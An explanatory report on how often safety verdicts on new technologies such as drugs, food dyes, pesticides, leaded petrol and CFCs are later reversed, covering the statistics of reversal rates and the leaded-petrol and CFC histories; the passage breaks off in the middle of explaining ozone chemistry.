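# How often early safety verdicts on new technologies are later reversed

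## What counts as a safety verdict and as its reversal

A safety verdict is a judgment by a regulator, an expert committee or a developer that a product is safe enough for a stated use. Examples include drug approvals and permits for food dyes, pesticides and industrial chemicals. Most people who depend on these verdicts never see the evidence. Doctors who prescribe a new medicine trust the approval, and so do their patients. Some verdicts turn out to be wrong. An expert committee cleared leaded petrol in the United States in 1926, and governments later banned it. Knowing how often this happens, and after how many years, helps people decide how much to trust a new verdict.

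New verdicts almost inevitably rest on limited evidence. Most pivotal trials behind US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to work by Joseph Ross and colleagues at Yale reported in The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors. The Canadian paper *How safe are new drugs?* (Lexchin, 2014) adds that trial participants are a fairly uniform group, and that some trials begin with a run-in period before random assignment, when investigators can drop people who tolerate the drug badly. Such trials will usually miss a side effect that affects one patient in 5,000 or takes three years to appear.

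### The four parts of a verdict

US rules on food additives build these limits into the definition of safety. *§ 170.3 Definitions*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), defines "safe" as "a reasonable certainty in the minds of competent scientists" that a substance does no harm under the conditions of its intended use. The same paragraph states that complete certainty is impossible in the present state of knowledge. A safety verdict therefore has four parts, and it can fail in any of them: the particular product, its particular use, the harms the assessors considered, and the period for which they had evidence.

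The product on sale may differ from the one that scientists studied. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013), a chapter of a European report, notes that most health research on mobile phones had used analogue handsets, although digital ones had since become standard. Drugs sold in several formulations raise a similar difficulty. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016), a worldwide review, includes drugs that had only one formulation withdrawn and drugs that returned to the market in a safer one.

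People can also use a technology in ways that safety studies have not yet covered. The studies of radio waves that Hansen and Tickner describe had mostly examined short exposure of the whole body, whereas phone users hold the source against their heads over a period of years. At that time nobody had completed a study of phone use among children.

A safety verdict also depends on which harms the assessors considered. Hansen and Tickner classify some disputed cases as "too narrow a definition of risk", where a product may lack the hazard under discussion but carry another. Pergolide, a drug for Parkinson's disease, was withdrawn from the Canadian market in 2007 because of damage to heart valves, a harm unrelated to the condition it treated. By Lexchin's dates, it had been approved for sixteen years.

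The period that the evidence covers is perhaps the easiest part of a safety verdict to forget. Most expert reviews up to 2013 concluded that mobile phones were probably no hazard after less than ten years of use. Several declined to clear longer use because many chronic diseases have a long latency, the delay between exposure and visible harm. This delay can be very long. Synthetic salmon calcitonin, a hormone drug, lost its approval because of cancers after more than 21 years on the Canadian register.

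Only some of these failures are errors. A verdict on analogue phones, for example, may remain true but give no assurance about digital ones. AI developers have begun to present their safety verdicts as safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting.

### Grades and directions of reversal

A reversal is an official change to a verdict's conclusion. A regulator may do as little as add a warning, or it may restrict who can use the product, withdraw it, or ban it. Onakpoya and colleagues describe a similar scale for medicines, from a new label warning through a contraindication (a statement that certain patients must not take the drug) to loss of the licence.

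The reversal rate can change by more than a factor of ten depending on how serious a safety action must be to count as a reversal. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved by a faster route between 2011 and 2020. The agency later took some safety action on 36 of them, or 69%. It added a new boxed warning, its most prominent kind, to six. Two, or under 4%, left the market for safety reasons.

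Whether and when a verdict counts as reversed also depends on which regulators are included. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* compares France, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom. At least one of these countries had issued a safety communication or a withdrawal for 53 new drugs, but all four had issued communications on only 17. Withdrawals vary even more between countries: of the 462 withdrawn drugs that Onakpoya and colleagues found, 179 were withdrawn in only one country and 43 worldwide. Dating a reversal by the first regulator to act anywhere therefore gives shorter times than following a single country. A withdrawal can also be undone. The leukaemia drug ponatinib came off the US market in 2013 because of life-threatening blood clots and returned two months later, according to *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*.

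Reversals towards "safe" also count. In January the FDA (2026) asked the makers of the weight-loss drugs Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound to remove a warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The labels had carried it since approval because of reports about older weight-loss medicines. FDA staff pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials of drugs in the same class as these three, with 107,910 patients. They also compared self-harm among 2.2 million people with diabetes who had started either a drug in that class or another treatment. Neither analysis showed an increased risk.

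That warning looks like a false alarm, a case where regulators treated a product as dangerous and it later proved not to pose the suspected risk. (The opposite error is a missed hazard, a real danger not recognised in the first verdict.) Hansen and Tickner set a demanding test for false alarms. Regulators must have acted, with a ban, a restriction or a labelling rule; deciding to do more research does not qualify. Later research must also show with at least "high confidence", which they put at 67 to 95%, that the suspected risk was absent.

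Many lifted warnings would fail that test. The FDA (2020) removed a boxed warning about amputations from the diabetes drug canagliflozin three years after imposing it. New trials had suggested a smaller but still raised risk, and had also shown benefits for the heart and kidneys. These findings changed the balance of benefits and risks, but the amputation risk stayed on the label in a less prominent place.

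An official reversal also does not settle who is right. The FDA removed statements on heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from the boxed warning on menopausal hormone therapy without convening one of its standing advisory committees. Its commissioner had instead invited a dozen doctors and researchers who overwhelmingly favoured the drugs, according to OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025). This report still uses official acts to mark reversals because they have dates.

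### A changed conclusion or a changed standard

A regulator can withdraw a product's authorisation without changing its view of the product's safety. The FDA (2025) revoked its authorisation of Red No. 3, a cherry-red food dye, after a petition cited two studies that showed cancer in male rats at high doses. The agency held that the mechanism behind these cancers does not occur in humans and that the available science does not support claims of human risk. It had to revoke the authorisation anyway because the Delaney Clause, a 1960 provision, bars it from authorising a colour additive that causes cancer in humans or animals. The FDA had not changed its view of the dye under the standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm in the intended use".

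The European Union's pesticide review shows the effect of a new standard on a much larger scale. Before 1993, about 1,000 active substances were on sale in at least one member state, under national rules that could vary widely. The EU then assessed their safety under a common standard. EUbusiness reported that about 250 passed and about 70 failed, while 67% of the total came off the market because companies submitted no dossier, submitted an incomplete one or withdrew it. Counting all the losses as reversals, rather than just the 70 failures, would inflate the count about tenfold. Even for those 70, the assessors found only that the evidence did not show safe use, which is weaker than a finding of harm.

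### Three intervals

How long a verdict lasts depends on which event counts as its end. Three measures start at the verdict. Time to first contrary evidence ends with the first published evidence against the verdict, time to reversal ends with the first official action that contradicts it, and time to end of use ends when people no longer sell or use the product.

The time to reversal and the time to end of use can differ by years. Canada approved the slimming drug sibutramine in December 2000 and issued a serious safety warning 454 days later, but the drug was not withdrawn until 3,571 days after approval. Its time to reversal was therefore a little over a year, and its time to end of use was almost ten years. Half of the 22 withdrawn drugs in Lexchin's study had no earlier serious warning, so for those the two dates nearly coincide. For Red No. 3, the gap comes from the compliance schedule,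 which gives food manufacturers until January 2027 to reformulate and makers of ingested drugs until January 2028.

Published studies rarely use exactly these intervals. Onakpoya and colleagues measure from a drug's launch. Among drugs launched after 1960, the median time to the first report of the adverse reaction was four years, and the median time to the first withdrawal in any country was ten. Because they count withdrawals but not earlier warnings, the ten-year figure overstates the time to a first official reversal. It also understates the time until use ended for the many drugs that stayed on sale elsewhere.

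### Why "how often" needs a denominator

People remember famous failures and rarely write about verdicts that held, such as the approval of a food dye that caused no trouble. The best-known collection of failures is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), which includes Hansen and Tickner's chapter. Its editor chose the topics with an editorial team and advisers, and its part on health hazards has nine chapters on missed hazards, including lead in petrol and DDT, and one on false alarms. The collection is useful for learning how verdicts fail, but it can't be used to calculate how often they fail because it leaves out the verdicts that held.

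The 462 withdrawals in Onakpoya and colleagues' review have the same limitation, which the researchers acknowledge by citing an estimate that withdrawn drugs make up less than 2% of FDA approvals between 1950 and 2011. Lexchin started instead with all 528 new substances that Canada approved from 1990 to 2009 and found that 22 (4.2%) had later left the market.

A reversal rate depends on which total the reversals are divided by. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) counted 396 "medical reversals", a concept related to the reversal of a safety verdict. A medical reversal occurs when a randomised trial finds that an established practice is no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care. The 396 reversals made up 6% of all the original articles screened, 13% of the randomised trials, and 24% of the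 trials that tested an established practice. None of these figures is the share of all medical practices that would fail a trial, since researchers do not pick practices to test at random.

A verdict that still stands has not necessarily been confirmed. Hansen and Tickner found that in about a third of 88 alleged false alarms, the science remained unsettled and critics had mistaken a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety. Standing verdicts still belong in the denominator, and recording how long each has stood makes it possible to calculate a reversal rate, the share of standing verdicts that regulators reverse per year.

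### One hundred invented products

Suppose regulators cleared 50 products twenty years ago and another 50 four years ago, and the two groups are equally risky. In each group, one verdict is reversed every two years, starting two years after clearance. By today, 10 of the older verdicts and 2 of the newer ones have been reversed.

| | 50 older products | 50 newer products |
|---|---|---|
| Years of follow-up | 20 | 4 |
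| Verdicts reversed so far | 10 (20%) | 2 (4%) |
| Median time to reversal, reversed products only | 11 years | 3 years |
| Reversed within four years of clearance | 2 | 2 |
| Reversal rate | 1.1% a year | 1.0% a year |

The median time to reversal among the twelve reversed products is nine years, but this figure leaves out verdicts that still stand. Of the older 50 verdicts, four were reversed within nine years, and 40 still stand after twenty. The median lifespan of a verdict in this group is therefore more than twenty years, though nobody can yet tell how much more.

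The other error is to read a trend across the columns. The groups are identical by construction, except that the newer one has had little time for reversals. This makes newer verdicts look five times as sound when judged by the share reversed. It also shortens the median time to reversal, so it looks as if verdicts are now reversed almost four times as fast, or as if regulators have become quicker to act.

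Statisticians call data of this kind right-truncated, meaning that a case enters the sample only if the event has already happened. In *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021) give the example of people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on 20 March would be in the sample only if they died in under 16 days, and someone who fell ill on 31 March only if they died in under five. Patients who fell ill later would therefore seem to die faster, even if the disease had not changed.

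The same mathematics applies to verdicts. Let F(t) be the share of all verdicts reversed within t years, and τ the longest follow-up available. A list of reversed products alone can be used to estimate only the ratio F(t)/F(τ), not F(t) itself. Among the older invented products, F(10) is 10% and F(20) is 20%, so the ratio is one half. It would also be one half if F(10) were 50% and F(20) were 100%. The remedy is to start from all the verdicts, follow each one forward, record those not yet reversed as having lasted at least as long as they were followed, and compare groups at equal ages.

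Both problems occur in real studies. In Onakpoya and colleagues' review, the median time from launch to first withdrawal is 18 years for all drugs and 10 for those launched after 1960. They attribute much of the faster detection to better surveillance, which may be right. The search cutoff would also shorten the median by itself, because the search ended in 2014 and a drug launched in 2004 could be included only if it was withdrawn within ten years.

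*Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* reports what may be a false improvement. Antibody drugs approved before 2013 had acquired a boxed warning after approval more often than those approved between 2013 and March 2020. But the newer drugs had had little more than seven years at most to acquire one, and an earlier study, summarised in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, found that only half of new boxed warnings arrive within seven years of a drug's introduction.

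A steady withdrawal rate can also hide a change in how soon drugs are withdrawn. Of the drugs Canada approved in 1990–1994, 3.9% were eventually withdrawn, compared with 4.4% of those approved in 2005–2009. Lexchin took the steady share to mean that the system's ability to keep dangerous drugs off the market had not changed. By his dates, however, only one of the five withdrawals in the earlier group came within five years of approval, compared with all five in the later group. These numbers are too small to prove that the system got worse, and two of the later five withdrawals concerned weak efficacy or the conduct of trials. But the later group had been observed for less than nine years, and Lexchin warns that more withdrawals may follow, especially among the newest drugs.

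## Leaded petrol, from its clearance in 1926 to the end of sales

Leaded petrol contains a small amount of tetraethyl lead, which stops engine "knock", the premature ignition of fuel in the cylinder. Thomas Midgley, who later developed the CFC refrigerants, and his colleagues at General Motors (GM) found this effect in December 1921. The fuel went on sale on 1 February 1923 under the name "ethyl", which avoided the word "lead".

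In October 1922, before leaded petrol went on sale, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that it might be "a serious menace to the public health", because lead dust would probably stay close to the ground on busy streets. One official there proposed experiments. As Rosner and Markowitz recount in *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985), a division director objected that these might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. The Surgeon General, who headed the Service, then asked the manufacturers about the danger. Midgley replied that they had considered it very seriously but had no experimental data.

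The first deaths were among workers who made the concentrated additive. In late October 1924 five men died within days at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and 35 of their 44 surviving colleagues developed severe symptoms, including hallucinations. Workers had already died at GM and DuPont sites. Rosner and Markowitz's figures add up to at least 11 deaths at the three sites, and Kovarik's figures in *ETHYL* (2005) add up to at least 19. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol.

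The makers suspended sales on 5 May 1925, and the Surgeon General held a one-day conference in Washington on 20 May. (The European Environment Agency gives 24 May, but the report of the expert committee set up after the conference gives 20 May.) Industry speakers argued that nobody had shown a danger to the public. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public and the government noticed. The conference asked for a publicly funded committee of seven experts to study the question and report by January if possible.

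### What the 1926 committee measured

The Surgeon General's committee (1926) set aside the factory deaths because they involved the concentrate, and its task was to judge the diluted fuel that motorists bought. It wanted evidence from ordinary use. Sales had stopped, but some users in Dayton and Cincinnati still had stocks, and one Dayton company had run its cars on leaded petrol since July 1923. During the autumn of 1925, a team led by J. P. Leake of the Public Health Service examined 252 adult men in five groups.

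| Group | Men | Work | More than 0.1 mg of lead per gram of ash in faeces | More than 0.3 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | Drivers, unleaded petrol | 35% | 6% |
| B | 77 | Drivers, leaded petrol | 34% | 2% |
| C | 21 | Garage and filling-station workers, unleaded petrol | 47% | 6% |
| D | 57 | Garage and filling-station workers, leaded petrol | 71% | 15% |
| E | 61 | Workers in two factories with heavy lead dust | 98% | 83% |

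Group E, drawn from factories where many cases of lead poisoning had occurred, served as a check on the tests. If the tests could not find lead poisoning in this group, a negative result among drivers would mean little.

One doctor took each man's work history and gave him a random number, and nobody who examined him afterwards knew which group he belonged to. Chemists in Washington measured the lead in his faeces. Other staff counted his "stippled" red blood cells, whose dark specks can indicate that the body has absorbed lead. The team also measured the strength of the forearm muscles, which lead poisoning can weaken, but learned almost nothing from this test.

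The doctors found no clear case of lead poisoning among the men who worked with leaded petrol, but they did find cases in group E. The two groups of drivers had almost the same amount of lead in their faeces, and 12% of each group showed definite stippling. But garage workers who handled leaded petrol excreted more lead and had more stippled cells than those who did not. Within group D, the men with greater exposure excreted more lead. The committee thought leaded petrol had probably caused the increase, and that the results suggested "a beginning storage of lead". It considered the effect slight compared with that in group E, and too small to have produced symptoms so far.

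The safety verdict was the committee's conclusion that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided that proper regulations controlled its distribution and use. The committee did not declare the fuel safe, and the study it relied on had found some absorption of lead.

### What the study could not show

The study was careful for a project of a few months. It was more independent than the animal experiments that the US Bureau of Mines had published in 1924. GM paid for those experiments under a contract that gave the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, the right to approve publications. The study's main weakness was that it examined workers, while the verdict covered the whole population.

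The comparison between drivers could not measure how much lead leaded petrol added to city air. Groups A and B both drove in Dayton and breathed much the same street air, so a difference between them would have shown only the extra lead a man received from his own vehicle. The committee noticed that group A was taking in lead from some "undetermined source". It had no stippling results from people who were neither drivers nor garage workers, and its only results for lead in faeces from such people came from ten laboratory employees in Washington.

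One member estimated the public's exposure in what he called a "very tentative" calculation. Kovarik traces this estimate to a test in Ethyl's laboratory, in which about 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. He argues that such deposits would build up only early in an engine's life, so the test understated how much lead would later come out of the exhaust.

The committee acknowledged most of the study's other limits, but the one large gap it did not mention was the absence of children from the study. The median exposure was about two years, and the committee wrote that the negative clinical result held only for that period. It called the sample relatively small. It warned that longer experience might show that even slight storage of lead led to recognisable poisoning in susceptible people, or to "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". It also warned that conditions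 might become very different from those in the study if leaded petrol came into wide use. For these reasons, it wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue it.

The committee's conclusion about drivers applied to petrol with no more than one part of tetraethyl lead in 1,500, but its suggested regulations allowed about a fifth more, one part in 1,260 (roughly 3 cubic centimetres per US gallon). According to the U.S. Public Health Service's *Report, Surgeon General's Ad Hoc Committee on Tetraethyl Lead* (1959), the higher limit came from the commercial practice of the time and had no basis in hygiene.

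### The follow-up that did not happen

Sales resumed in June 1926. The Ethyl Corporation promised to follow the proposed regulations voluntarily, and no state ever made them law. The Public Health Service did not continue the investigation. Robert Kehoe, a doctor who worked for Ethyl, argued that since the committee had found no immediate danger, the industry should pay for further studies under the Service's supervision. Rosner and Markowitz say this directly contradicted the committee's recommendation. In 1959 a second federal committee called it "regrettable" that nobody had carried out the investigations, because measurements of lead in people's bodies since 1926 would have allowed a more objective decision.

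Meanwhile, conditions changed, as the first committee had said they might. While its verdict stood, yearly American use of tetraethyl lead rose about five hundredfold, from 1 million pounds in 1926 to 510 million in 1956, according to figures Ethyl gave to the U.S. Public Health Service. The average amount in American motor petrol rose from 0.03 to 2.32 cc per gallon over the same period.

Officials also dropped the caveats. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol on the grounds that it was "entirely safe" for motorists and the general public. No new study of the public's health supported this stronger claim.

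### Kehoe's threshold

Most of the research that followed came from Kehoe, whom GM had hired in 1924 to investigate the poisonings at its plants. Kovarik summarises Kehoe's position in four claims: people absorb lead naturally, the body has ways of coping with it, lead is harmless below a certain threshold, and the public's exposure is far below it.

Kehoe first compared men who handled tetraethyl lead with other workers in the same plant and found lead in both groups. Critics pointed out that the second group had probably breathed the same fumes. He therefore went to a remote farming village outside Mexico City, where he found lead in the food, the utensils and the villagers' excreta. He concluded that lead in the body was normal.

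To show that the body could cope with lead, Kehoe recorded everything that volunteers ate, drank and excreted over many months. He estimated that an American adult took in about 0.33 milligrams of lead a day from food and drink and absorbed no more than a tenth of it. The volunteers excreted about 0.02 milligrams a day more than they swallowed, which he attributed to lead in the air. He argued that because intake and output otherwise balanced, lead did not keep accumulating under normal conditions. From studies of lead workers and volunteers, he set the threshold at about 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre (a tenth of a litre) of blood.

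This argument has two weak points. Kehoe inferred that lead in the body was natural because he found it everywhere, but industrial lead might have reached everyone he tested, including the Mexican farmers. His threshold also marked the onset of symptoms a doctor could recognise, so a child who learned a little more slowly would not have counted as a case. The balance studies do not rule out such harm, because a body can excrete as much lead as it takes in and still hold a harmful amount.

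The companies with most at stake, GM, DuPont and Ethyl, paid for this work. They gave an initial $130,000 for a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, with Kehoe as its director. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) reports that the lead industry paid all of Kehoe's salary except for one dollar a year from the university. Kehoe, who was also Ethyl's medical director, described his laboratory as the only source of new information on safe levels of lead for workers and the public.

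A later federal committee used the measurements, and industry funding does not make them wrong. But the funding meant that hardly anyone else was choosing which questions to study. This mattered because Kehoe had promised at the 1925 conference that Ethyl would stop selling leaded petrol as soon as somebody showed an actual hazard. Nriagu, a severe critic, argues that this put the burden of proof on the public while the industry controlled most of the research that could have met it.

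### The 1959 decision to allow more lead

In November 1958 Ethyl's president asked the Surgeon General about raising the maximum from 3 to 4 cc per gallon. The Public Health Service had no legal power over the lead content of petrol, but it convened an expert committee, which met for two days in January 1959. Representatives of Ethyl and DuPont presented the technical and medical data, including a long memorandum by Kehoe.

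The committee wrote that it lacked the medical data to give a conclusive answer, and that some authorities believed Americans were already close to the tolerable limit of lead absorption. But it found that the available data did not indicate a significant increase in the hazard to public health. It accepted the new maximum on condition that the average content rise by no more than 0.25 cc in any year and not exceed 3.2 cc after five years. It also asked for studies of lead in city air and in people's bodies.

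These conditions required little of the industry. Ethyl itself forecast that, under the higher maximum, the average would rise from 2.19 cc in 1959 to 3.07 cc in 1963, by less than 0.25 cc a year. The committee had in effect renewed the 1926 verdict for a larger dose, while stating that the evidence needed to check that verdict did not exist.

### Patterson's challenge to "normal" lead

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to study lead pollution while working out the age of the Earth. He had to measure tiny amounts of lead in meteorites, and found that lead from the air, water, clothing and his own hair contaminated the samples. The strict procedures he developed to keep it out also let him distinguish natural traces of lead from modern pollution, which earlier studies had confused.

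In a 1965 paper in *Archives of Environmental Health*, Patterson estimated that preindustrial air contained about 0.0005 micrograms of lead per cubic metre. City air in the 1960s contained more than 1 microgram, about 2,000 times as much. He also estimated that the lead in a typical American's blood was at least 100 times the natural level. Other accounts of his work give different ratios, including 600 for the lead in the whole body, but all put modern levels far above natural ones.

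Patterson's ratio meant that a "normal" blood lead level could no longer serve as evidence of safety. Kehoe had reported an average of a little under 30 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood, and he thought poisoning began at around 80. If the natural level was below 0.3, as the ratio implies, the average American was within a factor of three of recognised poisoning and at least a hundredfold above the natural level.

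Patterson inferred that people were being harmed, but had not shown that anyone was ill. He based the inference on the size of the increase and on the view that a poison's effects grow continuously with dose, with no threshold. Kehoe reviewed the paper for the journal and recommended publication so that others could demolish it. Both men testified at Senate hearings in 1966. Kehoe said that the evidence against a present hazard was better than ever, and Patterson attacked health agencies for relying on the industry's data. By then Patterson had lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. His later measurements of polar ice and ocean sediments supported his original finding.

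### The rules of the 1970s

The first strong pressure to remove lead from petrol came from efforts to cut other pollutants. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required 90% cuts in carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel from car exhausts. GM chose to meet this requirement with the catalytic converter, which uses platinum to break down these gases in the exhaust system. Carmakers began fitting converters to new cars in 1975 and 1976. Because lead ruins the platinum, those cars could run only on unleaded petrol.

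Medical staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted a separate limit to protect health, because they feared lead would return if somebody found a substitute for platinum. In late 1973 the agency ordered refiners to cut their petrol's average lead content from about 2.2 grams per gallon to 1.7 grams in 1975 and 0.5 grams in 1979. This was the first US federal action to contradict the 1926 verdict, almost 48 years after the committee gave it.

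Ethyl and DuPont sued, arguing that lead in the air had poisoned nobody and that any effects at low doses did not amount to harm. A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington agreed with them in 1974 and set the rules aside as "arbitrary and capricious". In March 1976 the full court reversed that decision. It held that the relevant section of the Clean Air Act was precautionary, so the EPA did not have to prove actual harm before it acted. The agency could also consider lead from petrol together with lead from all other sources, rather than by itself. The companies then lost an appeal to the Supreme Court.

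The reversal therefore combined new evidence with a new standard. In 1926 the committee had found no good grounds to prohibit the fuel. Fifty years later the law allowed regulators to act on well-founded suspicion, which was close to what Henderson had wanted in 1925.

### Needleman and the children's teeth

Good evidence of harm to children without symptoms was only beginning to appear. *Neuropsychological dysfunction in children with chronic low-level lead absorption* (1975) compared 46 apparently healthy children who averaged 48 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood with 78 similar children who averaged 27. All lived near a large smelter. The more exposed group scored significantly lower on the performance part of an intelligence test, although its average blood lead level was well under Kehoe's threshold.

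Blood tests show recent exposure to lead, but the damage may date from years earlier. Lead also settles in teeth, and children shed their milk teeth from about the age of six. Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician and psychiatrist, and his colleagues therefore asked first- and second-grade pupils in two Massachusetts towns for their milk teeth, and more than 2,100 children gave at least one.

The team then compared the children at the two ends of the range. According to The Pump Handle, a public health blog, the 58 high-lead children had at least 27 parts per million of lead in their dentine, the hard tissue under the enamel, and the 100 low-lead children had less than 5.1. *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children with elevated dentine lead levels* (1979) reported that the high-lead group did significantly worse on a standard intelligence test, on measures of attention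 and on several tests of hearing and language. The European Environment Agency puts the difference in IQ at about five points. None of the 39 other variables the researchers studied could explain the differences.

The study also examined classroom behaviour across the whole range of exposure. Teachers had answered eleven questions about each child, such as whether the child was easily distracted. Among all 2,146 children whose teeth were analysed, problem behaviour became more frequent as the lead level rose. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the view that lead does harm only at levels that cause visible poisoning.

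The study was observational, so unmeasured differences between the families could have contributed to the result. It also could not distinguish lead from petrol from lead in paint or other sources. Critics with ties to the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating data, but official inquiries upheld his work. Later research strengthened the main result. A pooled analysis of seven groups of children, which the European Environment Agency cites, linked a rise in blood lead from under 1 to 10 micrograms per decilitre with a loss of about six IQ points. The next 10 micrograms had a smaller effect. Most of the measurable harm therefore seems to occur at levels that Kehoe considered safe.

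In the United States, Needleman's study probably did more to sustain the removal of lead from petrol and justify the stricter limits of the 1980s than to start the policy. It is sometimes remembered as the reason governments removed lead, but it appeared more than five years after the EPA's rules and three years after the court upheld them.

### Falling blood lead

The phase-down also tested the industry's old claim that petrol contributed little to the lead in people's bodies. Between 1976 and 1980, refiners' use of lead fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. Two sources report that young children's blood lead fell by more than three quarters, though they differ on the starting level. The European Environment Agency gives a fall from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 3.2 in 1991, and Kovarik gives a fall from 16.5 in the mid-1970s to 3.6 in 1996.

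Petrol does not account for all of the decline, because manufacturers also removed lead from household paint and the solder in food cans during these years. But the timing of the early decline closely matches the reduction of lead in petrol, and lead in Philadelphia's air fell by about three quarters between 1977 and 1980. The 1926 committee had been unable to measure how much exhaust added to the public's exposure, and this became clear only when lead was removed from petrol.

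### How much the catalytic converter mattered

The catalytic converter almost certainly ensured that leaded petrol would eventually disappear from American roads. Once new cars could not use it, sales had to shrink as owners scrapped their old cars. The EPA's 1973 health rule, by contrast, aimed for half a gram of lead per gallon and would have left leaded petrol on the market.

Drivers replaced old cars slowly, however, so leaded fuel still made up 40% of American petrol sales in 1985, ten years after the first catalytic converters. The EPA then lowered its limit from 1.1 grams of lead per gallon to 0.5 in July 1985 and to 0.1 in January 1986. Replacing cars could not have cut lead by that much in six months. The phase-out became complete because of the converter, but much of its speed came from the limits on lead.

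The European evidence is similar. West Germany limited lead in petrol to 0.4 grams per litre in 1972 and 0.15 grams in 1976, on scientific advice and well before it needed unleaded fuel for catalytic converters. Unleaded petrol followed in the 1980s, when a British campaign about children's health coincided with German alarm over dying forests, which led Germany to want converters. Nigel Haigh, in a short history for the European Environment Agency, thinks the 1985 European directive on unleaded petrol might have failed or come later if either concern had been absent. He also asks what would have happened if converters had been invented that tolerated lead. The health evidence might eventually have been enough to end sales, but this was never tested in a large market.

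### The end of sales

The United States banned the sale of leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1 January 1996, so 1995 was the last year of sale. The ban did not cover fuel for aircraft, racing cars, farm equipment or boats. The European Environment Agency also dates the complete phase-out to 1995, when leaded petrol made up 0.6% of sales. Kovarik writes at one point that it was off the market by 1986, but some remained on sale after the lead limit fell to 0.1 grams that year.

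Other countries took longer. The European Union banned most leaded petrol in 2000, and 25 African countries agreed on a phase-out plan in 2001. By about 2010 unleaded fuel made up an estimated 99% of world petrol sales. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

The United States reversed the January 1926 verdict after almost 48 years. Use ended there after 70 years and worldwide after 95. The time to first contrary evidence depends on what counts as evidence. Patterson's paper, which undermined the main argument for safety, came after 39 years, but the committee had published the first sign of trouble, the extra lead in the garage workers of group D, with its verdict.

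## CFCs, from safe refrigerant to ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. For much of the twentieth century, manufacturers used them as coolants in refrigerators and air conditioners, and also as spray propellants, solvents and foaming agents. Thomas Midgley's team at General Motors developed them a few years after leaded petrol went on sale. Unlike the 1926 study of leaded petrol, the first tests of CFCs found no sign of trouble. Those results were correct, but the damage occurred in the atmosphere many kilometres above the ground, which nobody had thought to examine.

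### Tests for poison and fire

A refrigerator moves heat by evaporating a liquid inside the cabinet and condensing it again outside. Early machines used ammonia, sulphur dioxide, methyl chloride or dimethyl ether, and a leak could cause a fire, an explosion or a poisoning (Schummer 2020, *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*). Methyl chloride was especially dangerous because it has little smell. Methyl chloride leaking from household refrigerators killed several people in Chicago in the late 1920s.

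In 1928, Midgley's team set out to find a nontoxic, nonflammable refrigerant, and they settled on CFC-12 (CCl₂F₂). The Belgian chemist Frédéric Swarts had begun making such compounds in 1891, but they were so unreactive that he saw no commercial use for them. Midgley presented the new refrigerant to the American Chemical Society in April 1930 by inhaling a lungful and using it to blow out a candle.

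The US Bureau of Mines ran a more systematic test that year. It kept dogs, monkeys and guinea pigs in air containing 20% CFC-12 for seven or eight hours a day over several weeks, and found little sign of harm. Underwriters' Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation, then sorted refrigerants into six classes of toxicity. It put sulphur dioxide in the most toxic class, ammonia in the second, methyl chloride in the fourth and CFC-12 in the least toxic.

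Those findings still stand. The current American standard for refrigerants places CFC-12 in class A1, for gases of low toxicity that do not spread flame. Doctors later learned that people who deliberately inhale concentrated propellant can die of a disturbed heart rhythm, but an ordinary leak from a kitchen refrigerator does not expose anyone to that much gas.

The 1930 safety verdict concerned leaks into a room. Manufacturers soon used CFCs in products that release them by design, such as hairspray. A spray can empties into the air within weeks, while a refrigerator may hold its refrigerant for years. According to Schummer, production of the two main compounds, CFC-11 and CFC-12, rose from about 20,000 tonnes in 1945 to more than 800,000 tonnes in 1974.

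### How an inert gas destroys ozone

Ozone (O₃) is a form of oxygen whose molecules have three atoms. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, between about 15 and 50 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet (UV) light from the sun that damages living cells. Ozone forms when UV light splits an ordinary oxygen molecule (O₂) into two atoms and each atom joins another O₂ molecule. When ozone absorbs UV light it loses an atom, which usually forms ozone again. The thickness of the ozone layer depends on how fast ozone forms and how fast other reactions turn it back into ordinary oxygen, so a substance that speeds up only those reactions will thin the layer.

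CFCs reach the stratosphere because almost nothing stops them on the way. They do not wash out in rain or react with other gases in the lower atmosphere, and the sunlight there lacks the wavelengths that would break them apart. Winds mix them around the world, and over decades they drift upwards. In the stratosphere they meet UV light with a wavelength below 220 nanometres, which knocks off a chlorine atom:

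CCl₂F₂ + UV light → CClF₂ + Cl

The chlorine atom then takes part in two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

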